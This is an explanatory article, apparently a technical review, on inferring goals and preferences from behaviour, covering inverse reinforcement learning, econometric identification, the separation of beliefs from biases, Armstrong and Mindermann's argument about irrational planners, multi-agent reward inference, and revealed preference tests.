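*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks only the part of another player's reward that matters strategically, rather than the exact reward. That part isn't enough to explain why someone acts as they do. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that inferred preferences can be wrong and still be useful for imitation, whereas a researcher who wants to know an agent's motives needs them to be right. In the Home and Work example, the original and shaped rewards work equally well for imitation, but only the original rewards describe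 a man who gets something out of a day at Work.

### The same result in econometrics

Econometricians reached this conclusion well before researchers in inverse reinforcement learning. In 1987 John Rust developed a model of *dynamic discrete choice* and applied it to the replacement of bus engines. In such models, people choose repeatedly from a short list of options and take the future into account. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that if two reward functions in a model of this type produce the same choice probabilities, they differ only by what computer scientists call potential shaping. Kang restates their theorem alongside Cao and colleagues' version and proves that the two fields' standard models are mathematically the same.

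Economists usually resolve the ambiguity with a *normalisation*, a convention that picks out one of the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. The most common normalisation fixes the reward for one action in each situation, often at zero. Another makes the rewards in each situation add up to zero. Kang stresses that fixing one action's reward does not rule out any pattern of behaviour.

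However, the choice of convention can matter a lot. Suppose two economists study the man who leaves Home on 20 per cent of days and Work on 60 per cent. One sets the reward for staying to zero at both places, while the other sets the reward for switching to zero. The table shows the rewards each economist infers, and how often each would expect the man to try to leave if half of all attempts failed.

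| | Staying set to zero | Switching set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying at Home | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reward for leaving Home | −7.6 | 0 |
| Reward for staying at Work | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reward for leaving Work | 6.6 | 0 |
| Predicted attempts to leave Home | 11% | 21% |
| Predicted attempts to leave Work | 74% | 59% |

Both utility functions fit the existing data exactly. One economist would conclude that the man hates leaving Home and loves leaving Work, and the other that he is fairly content in both places. Their predictions also differ once switching becomes unreliable, so a convention can't replace evidence when conditions may change. Sometimes there is a good reason to choose a particular convention, for example if one option really is to do nothing and gain nothing.

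Kang shows that no record of situations and actions could tell us whether the noise in people's choices is partly random or comes from influences the observer cannot see, as economists assume. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that methods can produce the same policy even when their rewards have different meanings.

Closing the direct route would help the cyclist if his 20 trips on it were mistakes, but it would make him worse off if he took it to avoid a headwind in the park.

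## Separating goals from beliefs and reasoning errors

The methods described so far mostly assume that the observer knows how an agent turns its goals into choices. With real people, the observer has to infer both this process and the people's beliefs about the world from the same behaviour used to infer their goals.

Suppose a woman leaves her umbrella at home. She may not mind getting wet, or she may not expect rain. As in the earlier umbrella example, carrying it lowers her utility by 1 unit and a soaking lowers it by *c*. If she puts the chance of rain at *q*, she leaves the umbrella behind whenever *qc* is less than 1. A woman who puts the chance of rain at 10 per cent and would lose 5 units from a soaking makes this choice. So does one who puts it at 60 per cent and would lose only 0.8. If both learn that rain is certain, only the first will take her umbrella.

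If the true chance is 60 per cent and the observer assumes that both women know it, the observer will conclude that each of them loses less than 1.7 units from a soaking, which is badly wrong for the first woman.

### Preferences and expectations

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, uses the earlier bargaining game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing, to illustrate the problem. Proposers, who decide how to split the money, often offer half. Experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness, but a proposer who cares only about money might also offer half for fear that the other player will refuse anything less.

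Manski considers six types of proposer, one for each combination of two utility functions and three sets of expectations. Selfish proposers value only their own payoff. Fair-minded proposers value the product of the two payoffs, which is highest when the payoffs are equal. The table shows what each type would offer out of $12.

| How the proposer expects the chance of acceptance to rise | Selfish offer | Fair-minded offer |
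|---|---|---|
| From 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $3 | $6 |
| From 0 for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $6 | $6 |
| From 0 for an offer of nothing to 100% for the whole sum | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer half, including two of the selfish ones. An experimenter could remove the ambiguity by taking away the second player's right to refuse. Expectations would then no longer matter, and selfish proposers would keep everything.

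Outside the laboratory, economists usually assume that people have *rational expectations*, meaning that they know the true probabilities. Manski thinks this is often implausible. For example, young people deciding whether to go to college would have to know how much college would raise their earnings, which labour economists still debate.

A researcher who makes a wrong assumption about people's expectations can miss a motive. Suppose college raises earnings most for the ablest students, but students don't know this and all expect the average gain. Their ability then doesn't affect how profitable they think college is. A researcher who assumes that students know their own likely gains may conclude that they don't care about money.

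Manski's remedy is to ask people what they expect, as a percentage, and combine the answers with data on their choices. The answers are often reasonable. In a 1994 survey of American workers, men put their chance of having no health insurance a year later at 15 per cent on average, and 15 per cent of the men in a new sample the next year were uninsured. But the men surveyed in 1994 put their chance of being burgled within a year at 16 per cent, when the actual rate was 5 per cent.

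Mistaken beliefs like this are a good reason to measure beliefs instead of assuming they are correct. Suppose a man who expects a burglary with a probability of 16 per cent will pay up to $320 a year for an alarm that would certainly prevent one. He is acting as if a burglary would cost him $2,000. A researcher who assumed the man knew the true rate of 5 per cent would put the figure at $6,400.

However, some answers may not reflect the beliefs people act on. Americans aged 15 and 16 put their chance of dying before age 20 at about 20 per cent on average, some 50 times the historical rate. If teenagers don't act on that estimate, using it to infer their preferences would introduce a new error.

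Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, review how economists use people's answers to questions about their expectations. For example, a worker who saves very little may be impatient or may expect a generous state pension, and asking about the expected pension helps to separate the two explanations. They also point out that a new policy may change what people expect, so a researcher who wants to predict its effects needs a model of how people form beliefs as well as data on their current beliefs.

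### When money is worth more in the rain

Even an observer who can offer someone any bet may be unable to separate beliefs from preferences. Suppose a man would rather win $10 if it rains tomorrow than $10 if it stays dry. He may think rain is more likely than not, or he may put the chance of rain at only 30 per cent but value money three times as much on a wet day, when he will need a taxi. In the second case, the bet on rain is worth 0.3 × 3 × 10 = 9 units to him, and the bet on dry weather is worth 0.7 × 1 × 10 = 7.

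This is an example of *state-dependent utility*. Someone who values money equally in all weathers and puts the chance of rain at 9/16 (about 56 per cent) would make the same choices between all such bets. The choices depend only on the product of probability and utility, so doubling one and halving the other does not change them.

Paying the man for an accurate forecast would not help, because the payment would be a bet on the weather. The observer has to assume that money is worth the same to him whatever the weather, or trust what he reports when nothing is at stake.

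### Any reward fits some planner

People also procrastinate, give in to temptation and miscalculate. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) covers all such failings with a single concept, the *planner*. The planner *p* is the process, rational or flawed, by which an agent turns its reward function *R* into a policy π, so π = *p*(*R*). The observer knows π and wants to find both *p* and *R*.

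Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly. Even then, behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because any reward function *R* can be paired with a planner that ignores *R* and always produces the observed policy.

For example, suppose a friend offers a man a cigarette four times a day. The man declines in the morning, at midday and in the afternoon, but always accepts in the evening. Many people would guess that he wants to give up smoking and that his resolve fails when he is tired. The table lists this explanation and four others that fit his behaviour equally well.

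| Reward | Planner | What would be best for him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for declining, 0 for smoking | Picks the higher reward by day, but always smokes in the evening | Never smoking |
| 0 for everything | Declines by day and smokes in the evening, whatever the rewards | Nothing matters |
| 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for the alternative | Picks the higher reward | What he does now |
| −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for the alternative | Picks the lower reward | The opposite of what he does now |
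| −1 for declining, 0 for smoking | Picks the lower reward by day, but always smokes in the evening | Always smoking |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three pairs in the middle of the table *degenerate*. The last pair reverses both the reward and the planner of the first pair.

Observing the man in a second environment would not show which of the five explanations is right, because all five can be extended to cover whatever he does there. This differs from the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, which a second environment can often remove. The choice between the explanations matters because they imply conflicting ways to help him.

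### How badly a helper could do

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm by *regret*, the difference between the highest total reward available and the total a policy achieves. They use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that a helper who knows nothing about the planner always risks serious harm. For any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

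We can see why by comparing any reward function with its negative. A policy's regret is how far its total reward under the original function is from the best possible total, and its regret under the negative is how far that same total is from the worst possible one. The two regrets add up to the gap between best and worst, so at least one must be half the gap or more.

Suppose the helper makes a single choice for the man between two actions, each with a reward between −1 and 1. Picking the wrong one could leave him 2 units worse off. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 unit, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss.

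This is a worst-case bound, so it matters only if the observer has no reason to think one reward function is more likely than its reverse.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann define the complexity of a planner and reward as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them both. Their argument that simplicity does not help has four steps:

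1. Given any pair that fits, one short instruction produces the policy: apply the planner to the reward. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any such pair.
2. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, "give 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else" defines a reward function.
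3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so every pair is about as complex as its reverse.

These steps assume a programming language in which such operations are short to write. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct planner and reward, but they would have to know both in advance.

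Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible account has to specify when people make mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds when they hear a new argument.

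### Could Occam's razor be enough?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objects that the correct pair could still be the simplest. A program for a degenerate pair has to include the policy, and the shortest way to specify the policy may be to write down the man's real reward and real planner and apply the planner to the reward. Every degenerate pair would then need a slightly longer program than the correct one. The correct pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour, and nobody has shown that the behaviour has a shorter description.

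Kokotajlo also objects that if degenerate explanations made Occam's razor useless for finding goals, they should make it useless for finding the laws of physics too. Physicists explain events by combining initial conditions with laws, and one degenerate explanation of this kind is that the universe began as an empty void, with a single law that lists everything that will ever happen.

Armstrong replied that the physicists' task corresponds to finding the policy, and that splitting the policy into a planner and a reward is a further step. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could solve their problem, but an observer of the smoker would still have to decide which of his choices were mistakes. Kokotajlo answered that physicists have to make a similar split, between laws and initial conditions, to work out what would have happened if things had started differently. Another participant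 thought the analogy failed because simple laws probably govern the universe, whereas it would be astonishing if a reward function in people's heads really drove their behaviour.

Armstrong also argued that the correct pair contains a detailed account of the man's mistakes, which the policy lacks. A program that specifies both his behaviour and his mistakes should therefore be longer than one that specifies only his behaviour. Kokotajlo replied that this argument assumes its conclusion. If the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the real planner and reward, the account of his mistakes adds almost no length. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but considered it evidence against the idea that nobody has found a simple way to derive people's mistakes from their behaviour.

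Kokotajlo is right that there is a gap here, since nobody knows the shortest description of any person's behaviour. But the reversed pair is a separate problem, and the comparison with physics does not solve it. Kokotajlo points out that one can add cancelling changes to any theory. For example, physicists could swap the labels "positive" and "negative" for electric charge throughout their theories without changing any prediction. That swap is harmless, but someone observing the smoker wants to know the sign of the reward. Choosing the simplest description does not settle the sign, because "picks the lower reward" is just as short as "picks the higher reward".

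A more practical objection is that people talk about what they want. The smoker may tell us that he is trying to quit. But speech is also behaviour, and a planner could make him say the opposite of what he wants. We would dismiss that possibility because we assume that people are usually sincere about such things. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative assumptions*. They do not deny that people often judge each other's goals correctly, but argue that people must rely on shared assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

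### Assuming that people are fairly competent

One such assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal for making an advanced AI system pursue a particular person's goals, combines it with a preference for simple utility functions. In its simplest version, the probability of a utility function *U* is proportional to

2^(−*K*) / *S*.

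*K* is the length in bits of the shortest description of *U*, so each extra bit halves the probability. *S* is the share of random policies that would do at least as well on *U* as the person's policy. A small *S* means the person would be unusually competent if *U* were the true goal.

The smoker makes four choices a day, each with two options, so he has 16 possible policies. The table compares three utility functions, assuming all 16 policies are equally likely.

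| What he might want | Policies that do at least as well as his | 1/*S* |
|---|---|---|
| Never to smoke | 5 of 16 | 3.2 |
| Always to smoke | 15 of 16 | 1.07 |
| To decline by day and smoke in the evening | 1 of 16 | 16 |

Under the assumption of competence, his behaviour favours wanting never to smoke over wanting always to smoke by three to one, which counts against the reversed pair. It favours wanting exactly what he does over wanting never to smoke by five to one, but that utility function takes longer to describe. If it needs three extra bits, the preference for simplicity counts against it by eight to one. This outweighs the five to one from his behaviour, so the method's result is that he wants to quit.

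If he gave in three times a day and held out only once, the same calculation would favour the hypothesis that he wants to smoke. Failing to live up to a goal most of the time can look like having the opposite goal. The proposal includes the caveat that people may do badly by the standards of the utility functions they would endorse. The method could then select a goal they would reject.

When a reader raised Armstrong's result, one of the proposal's authors answered that the method avoids the problem by favouring more intelligent agents. This is a fair answer, but it means that a preference for simplicity is not enough on its own. The method also needs a way to set the balance between simplicity and competence, and the proposal suggests finding it by testing the method on simpler agents whose goals are known.

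### Inferring biases together with preferences

A more modest approach is to list particular mistakes that people make and infer those mistakes along with people's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward *d* steps away at 1/(1 + *kd*) of its immediate value, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, the discounter prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Someone who plans to wait for the $110 will therefore switch to the $100 on the thirtieth day.

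In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which takes her past a doughnut shop, where she stops and eats a doughnut. Another branch was closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense if she wanted a doughnut all along. In a model that allows only random errors, the route would have to be a blunder. In Evans and colleagues' model, Alice could also be *naive*, meaning that she didn't foresee how tempting the doughnut would be up close.

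This explanation limits what her preferences can be. Suppose *k* is 1 and each step takes a minute. When Alice sets off, the nearer doughnut shop is 3 minutes away and the café is 6. She heads for the café, so its utility *C* and the doughnut's utility *D* must satisfy *C*/7 > *D*/4. When she reaches the doughnut shop on her route, the café is still 2 minutes away and she chooses the doughnut, so *D* > *C*/3. The café must therefore be worth between 1.75 and 3 times as much to her as the doughnut.

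Beth has similar preferences but is *sophisticated*, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. Alternatively, she may have taken that route because she was heading for a noodle shop she wrongly thought was open, then settled for the café. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such journeys without telling them what the traveller knew, they suggested false beliefs more often than temptation. False beliefs also scored higher than temptation in the researchers' model.

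Evans and colleagues then gave the model three journeys by a fictional traveller, who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 59 per cent that the traveller preferred the café, and of 50 people who saw the same journeys, 54 per cent thought so too. Both figures are close to an even split. The traveller had no true preference to recover, so the comparison shows only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. Still, a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts from the same journeys.

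The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by considering only a few kinds of planner. None of them systematically picks the lowest-value option, so the reversed explanations never arise. But if people make a mistake that none of these planners makes, the program has to treat it as noise, a false belief or a strange preference.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). This also requires assumptions, for example that people are close to rational or that the observer already knows what they want in some tasks. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach faces significant practical difficulties.

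### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of human reasoning will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how much small errors in the model can distort the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

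An observer who misjudges how noisy a noisily rational agent is will get the scale of the inferred rewards wrong, but not the ranking of policies. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is even very slightly wrong about the discount factor, or about how actions change the situation, the distance between the inferred and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

The result for discount factors relies on potential shaping, which adds rewards and penalties at different times that cancel only at the discount factor used to calculate them. Suppose a woman stays at home because she would enjoy a party 1 unit less than a night in. Her discount factor is 0.90 a day, but the observer thinks it is 0.91. The observer might infer that the party would give her 909 units of pleasure that day and 1,000 units of misery the next. With a discount factor of 0.91, that misery counts as 910 units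 today, so she is better off at home by 1 unit, which fits her behaviour. With her true discount factor it counts as 900, so under the inferred rewards she would be better off at the party by 9 units.

The example requires huge rewards that almost cancel. If the misery could not exceed 10 units, the same error in the discount factor would change the comparison by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, and that considering fewer reward functions might avoid the problem if they still include the true one.

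They illustrate errors about the environment with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it goes straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so the agent behaves the same way in both cases. An observer who wrongly believes that the grid is not slippery will see the agent keep trying to move right and infer that it likes going straight right, even though its reward for that outcome may be −1.

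The same problem arises when the person being observed is mistaken, because people plan using the probabilities they believe. An observer who is slightly wrong about a person's beliefs may therefore infer a reward that is far from the right one.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. If a man chooses tea over coffee 51 per cent of the time and the observer estimates 49 per cent, the observer infers the opposite preference. The preference in this example is weak, but Skalse and Abate prove that ruling out small reward functions does not remove the problem, since a reward function can be large mainly because of shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

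Experimental results are less discouraging than these worst cases. In their longer article, Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues tested inverse reinforcement learning with many models of human bias from psychology. Wrong models sometimes led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

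## Inferring goals when agents respond to one another

Manski's selfish proposers offered half the money because they expected the other player to refuse a smaller offer. Beliefs about other agents are especially hard to allow for, because those agents have goals and beliefs of their own. In *multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers try to infer a reward function for each agent from a record of how the agents behave together. When two mice approach the same food, for example, each one's path depends on how much it wants the food and on whether it expects the other to share, fight or retreat.

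Most methods assume that the agents have reached an *equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response, or a noisily rational response, to the others' policies. The observer can then assume that each agent expects the others to behave as they actually do.

### Several equilibria, one observed

Two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 3. If both hunt hare, each gets 1. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria, because a hunter who switched alone would get nothing. Data on one pair of hunters usually include only one of these equilibria. An observer who saw them catch hares for years might conclude that they don't like venison, when each hunts hare because they expect the other to.

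*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) uses a game of this kind to show how little an observer can learn from one equilibrium. If both hunters always hunt stag, the observer learns only that neither would gain by switching while the other hunts stag. That behaviour fits two very different games, one in which each hunter would switch to hare if their partner did, and one in which each prefers stag whatever their partner does.

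Noisy choices provide more information. If the hunters follow the usual formula for noisily rational choice, each hunts stag about 94 per cent of the time. The observer can infer from this that stag is better than hare by about 2.76 units on average, given what the partner does:

0.94*x* + 0.06*y* = 2.76.

Here *x* is the advantage of hunting stag when the partner hunts stag, and *y* is its advantage when the partner hunts hare. The true values are 3 and −1, but 2.87 and 1 fit the observed behaviour equally well, and they describe a hunter who would hunt stag even if the partner hunted hare. Freihaut and Ramponi show that, without further assumptions, an observer can recover only such averages over the other player's actions.

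They also rely on noise to leave just one equilibrium, which works only if there is enough noise. If the choice formula multiplies these payoffs by 4, the hunters can settle into either hunting stag almost always or hunting hare 97 per cent of the time.

### Earlier methods

Freihaut and Ramponi trace the first multi-agent version of inverse reinforcement learning to 2010, when Natarajan and colleagues studied agents under a central controller, which avoided the problem of conflicting goals. *Inverse equilibrium* methods instead look for payoffs that would make the observed play an equilibrium. Lin and colleagues did this in 2014 for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

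Some recent work in this tradition estimates all the sets of payoffs that fit the observed behaviour. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) works out how much data this takes. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which only one reward function fits. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers how rational the players are along with their rewards, but has to assume the overall size of the reward weights.

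*Mean-field models* simplify large crowds by letting each agent respond to the population's average behaviour instead of to each individual. Other methods model how agents reason about one another, without assuming an equilibrium. In *level-k reasoning*, a level-1 agent expects the others to act without strategy, a level-2 agent expects them to be at level 1, and so on. Tian and colleagues applied this idea to driving data in 2021. A driver who slows down at a junction may be cautious by nature, or may expect the other driver not to look.

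### Altruism or a taste for cooperating

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose an altruistic player adds α times the other player's payoff to its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 5, so the altruist cooperates if α is at least 2/3. A selfish player also cooperates in this case if it gets a bonus of at least 2 from the act of cooperating, perhaps out of a sense of duty.

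Observing both players against a defector would not distinguish them, because both would cooperate again. The altruist would compare 5α from cooperating with 1 + α from defecting, and would cooperate if α were at least 1/4. The selfish player would need a bonus of only 1 to cooperate.

The observer can distinguish the altruist from the player with the bonus by changing what the partner receives. Suppose the observer raises the payoff of any cooperator who meets a defector from 0 to 3. Against a cooperator, the altruist now compares 3 + 3α for cooperating with 5 + 3α for defecting, so it defects whatever the value of α, while the player with the bonus still cooperates.

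Players with the same goal can also behave differently. If both players have an α of 1/2, each does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. In equilibrium, one player can therefore always cooperate while the other always defects. An observer who attributed the difference to their goals would conclude that one is generous and the other selfish.

In a repeated game, a player may cooperate without altruism or a bonus. A selfish player does best by cooperating if it expects its partner to stop cooperating for good after one defection and its discount factor is at least 1/2.

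### Experiments that change who benefits

In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) varied whether anyone received a machine partner's earnings. Participants chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner, and the partner never moved after them, so they did not need to predict a response. They shared in 30 per cent of cases when the partner was human. With a machine partner, they shared in 24 per cent of cases if another participant received the machine's earnings, but in only 9 per cent if nobody did.

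Comparing the two machine conditions is more informative, because only the beneficiary differs. Most of the sharing evidently depended on someone receiving the money. The remaining 9 per cent needs another explanation, such as a habit of sharing, confusion, or a preference for outcomes with a larger total.

Comparing human and computer partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is less conclusive. In *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior*, people cooperated more with humans. Some said afterwards that they thought they could influence a human's later choices but not a computer's, and a selfish player with that belief would also cooperate more with humans.

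*Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma* reports 60 per cent cooperation with an opponent that participants knew was a computer, compared with an average of 47 per cent in 130 earlier single-round experiments. Altruism towards the opponent cannot easily explain this cooperation, unless the players imagined that someone received the computer's winnings.

Changes in behaviour over time can also mislead. In public-goods games, where players contribute to a shared pot, contributions often fall from round to round. Fair-minded players may be retaliating when others give less, or confused players may be gradually learning that contributing costs them money. Experimenters have usually shown players both their groupmates' decisions and their own earnings, so either explanation could be right. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important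 than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separated the two kinds of information and found more support for learning.

### Watching the same agents with different partners

An observer who cannot change the payoffs may still be able to watch an agent with several partners. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to separate altruism from *intrinsic rewards*, meaning what an agent wants for itself. In their model, agent *i* in a pair with agent *j* maximizes

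*R*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + λᵢ*r*ⱼ,

where *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the two intrinsic rewards and λᵢ is the altruism level, which plays the same role as α. A negative λᵢ means that the agent wants to harm its partner. In larger groups, λᵢ multiplies the average of the other members' intrinsic rewards.

A cook who makes soup with every partner probably likes making it, while one who makes soup only with partners who want it is probably doing it for them. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can recover everyone's altruism level exactly, and their intrinsic rewards up to a constant, if each agent appears in two groups and its partners behave differently enough in the two. With a single group, potential shaping leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous even if the altruism levels are known.

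The proof assumes that the agents play a noisy equilibrium with a known noise level, know what their partners want, and are equally altruistic towards everyone. The last assumption matters most for real people, because if a cook helps one colleague out of friendship and ignores another out of dislike, the method has to attribute the difference to something other than the cook's feelings towards them.

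Their main method does not require an exact equilibrium. It first estimates each group's policies from the recorded actions, then searches for rewards and altruism levels under which each agent's policy is close to a noisily rational response to the others.

In one test, four simulated agents played random games in groups of three. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the error in estimated altruism was 0.024 when the method was given data from all four possible groups and 0.352 when it was given the same amount of data from one group. A slower method, which models the observed behaviour as a noisy equilibrium, had an error of 0.040 with four groups and 0.059 with one, so data from several groups was not always essential. However, the slower method was less reliable in games with four players.

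The other test was a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked at a time. One wanted to deliver dishes, one to cook them, and one to do both. All were selfish or slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' rewards from 1,000 recordings, then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards and an altruism level they set between −8 and 8. The last column of the table gives the difference between the remaining chef's welfare with this partner and with one that knew the true rewards.

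| Method and data | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in chef's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Main method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Earlier method (MAMQL), one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

When the AI partner used the rewards from the earlier method, making it more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes left the chef worse off. The cause must be mistakes about intrinsic rewards, because the experimenters set the AI partner's altruism themselves. For example, if a chef blocks the cooking pot to annoy a colleague, the observer may infer that the chef likes having the pot blocked. An AI partner that tries to be kind will then block the pot, so the chef cannot cook.

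The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the earlier one could not use data from several groups and because the simulated chefs had exactly the kind of goal that the new method assumes.

### Leaders and followers among mice

In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) inferred separate rewards for real mice working in pairs. Both mice had to go to the same zone of an arena to earn a reward, and with training one mouse in each pair came to lead and the other to follow. Leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their location, while followers valued being close to their partner more than leaders did. The difference was statistically significant, but there were only five pairs.

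Zhang and colleagues claim only to recover rewards that are compatible with the behaviour, not the unique true rewards. They assume that each mouse correctly anticipates how its partner usually behaves. In simulations with known rewards, the correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.83 in a cooperative task but only 0.34 for one of the players in a competitive task.

Followers may stay close because they want the food reward and expect their partner to choose the zone, rather than because they enjoy company. The inferred rewards added a term for each mouse's position to a term for the distance between the two, so they could not directly represent the actual rule that both must be in the same zone. The apparent liking for closeness may instead reflect that rule. The two mice could even have the same goal and have settled into different roles, like the two players with an α of 1/2.

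### Learning enough to respond well

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* studies a player who commits to a policy and an opponent who responds in a noisily rational way. For example, a park ranger chooses how often to patrol the river and the road, and a poacher then hunts in the north or the south. The ranger prefers the poacher to go north, where there are few animals.

Suppose one type of poacher prefers the north when the ranger patrols the river and the south when the ranger patrols the road, and another type has the opposite preferences. For both types, the preferred place is worth 0.75 and the other 0.25. If the ranger divides patrols equally between the river and the road, both types go north half the time, so an observer cannot tell them apart with any amount of data. If the ranger always patrols the river, and the choice formula multiplies rewards by 4, the first type goes north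 88 per cent of the time and the second 12 per cent.

In general, a poacher's choices among *n* targets give only *n* − 1 independent figures for how often each is chosen relative to the others. If the reward function has more than *n* − 1 unknown weights, exact recovery from one fixed pair of policies is impossible. With fewer weights, it is possible only if the ranger's policy makes the targets differ in enough ways. This example has four unknown rewards, one for each combination of patrol and target, but only one independent figure.

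The study therefore sets a weaker aim, *strategic identifiability*. The ranger's best policy against a poacher with the inferred reward must also be nearly the best against the real poacher. The example shows that a fixed pair of policies can fail even this test, because the ranger's best policy against one type of poacher is the worst against the other.

The remedy is to vary the patrols and choose each new policy for how much the response is likely to reveal. After an initial exploratory phase, the ranger's expected loss from imperfect knowledge shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of further observations, so quadrupling the observations roughly halves the loss. The study proves that no method can improve much on this rate in the hardest cases.

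The researchers tested the approach on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements, with 23 patrol schedules and 23 places to poach. When the ranger's objective stayed the same, varying the patrols gave little advantage over the best method that used data from a fixed, already optimal patrol. When the researchers gave the ranger ten new objectives, such as protecting different areas, varying the patrols did better on average. The simulated poachers followed the choice formula that the approach assumes, and the approach was given the three features that could affect their rewards.

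Even a ranger who can try every patrol will not learn how much the poacher dislikes river patrols in general, because a dislike that is equally strong in the north and the south does not affect where the poacher hunts.

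## Whether the agents have a utility function at all

The simulated poachers had rewards for the ranger to learn. When Lee and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to agents without rewards, the algorithm still returned reward functions. Real people and animals may also be following habits, emotions or rules of thumb. Economists have a test that can sometimes show that no fixed utility function produced a record of choices.

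### A test for consistent purchases

Under *revealed preference theory*, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another would have cost less must prefer the first. Suppose a woman spends $5 a day on tea and coffee, and we have her purchases for two days.

| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
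|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 1 tea, 2 coffees | $5 | $4 |
| Friday | $2 | $1 | 2 teas, 1 coffee | $5 | $4 |

On Monday she could have bought Friday's drinks and had $1 left to buy more. If she always prefers more to less, she must prefer Monday's basket to Friday's. By the same reasoning, her choice on Friday implies that she prefers Friday's basket to Monday's. No fixed utility function that rises with the amounts of tea and coffee can explain both choices.

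Her purchases violate the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define as follows. Let *x*ₜ be the basket she buys when prices are *p*ₜ. She reveals a preference for *x*ₜ over another basket *x*ₛ if

*p*ₜ · *x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ · *x*ₛ,

which means that *x*ₛ would have cost no more. The preference is strict if *x*ₛ would have cost less. The axiom forbids any chain of purchases in which she prefers the first basket to the second, the second to the third and so on, but strictly prefers the last to the first. The argument that ruled out a fixed utility function for Ann, the consumer of bread and wine, used the shortest kind of chain, with two purchases.

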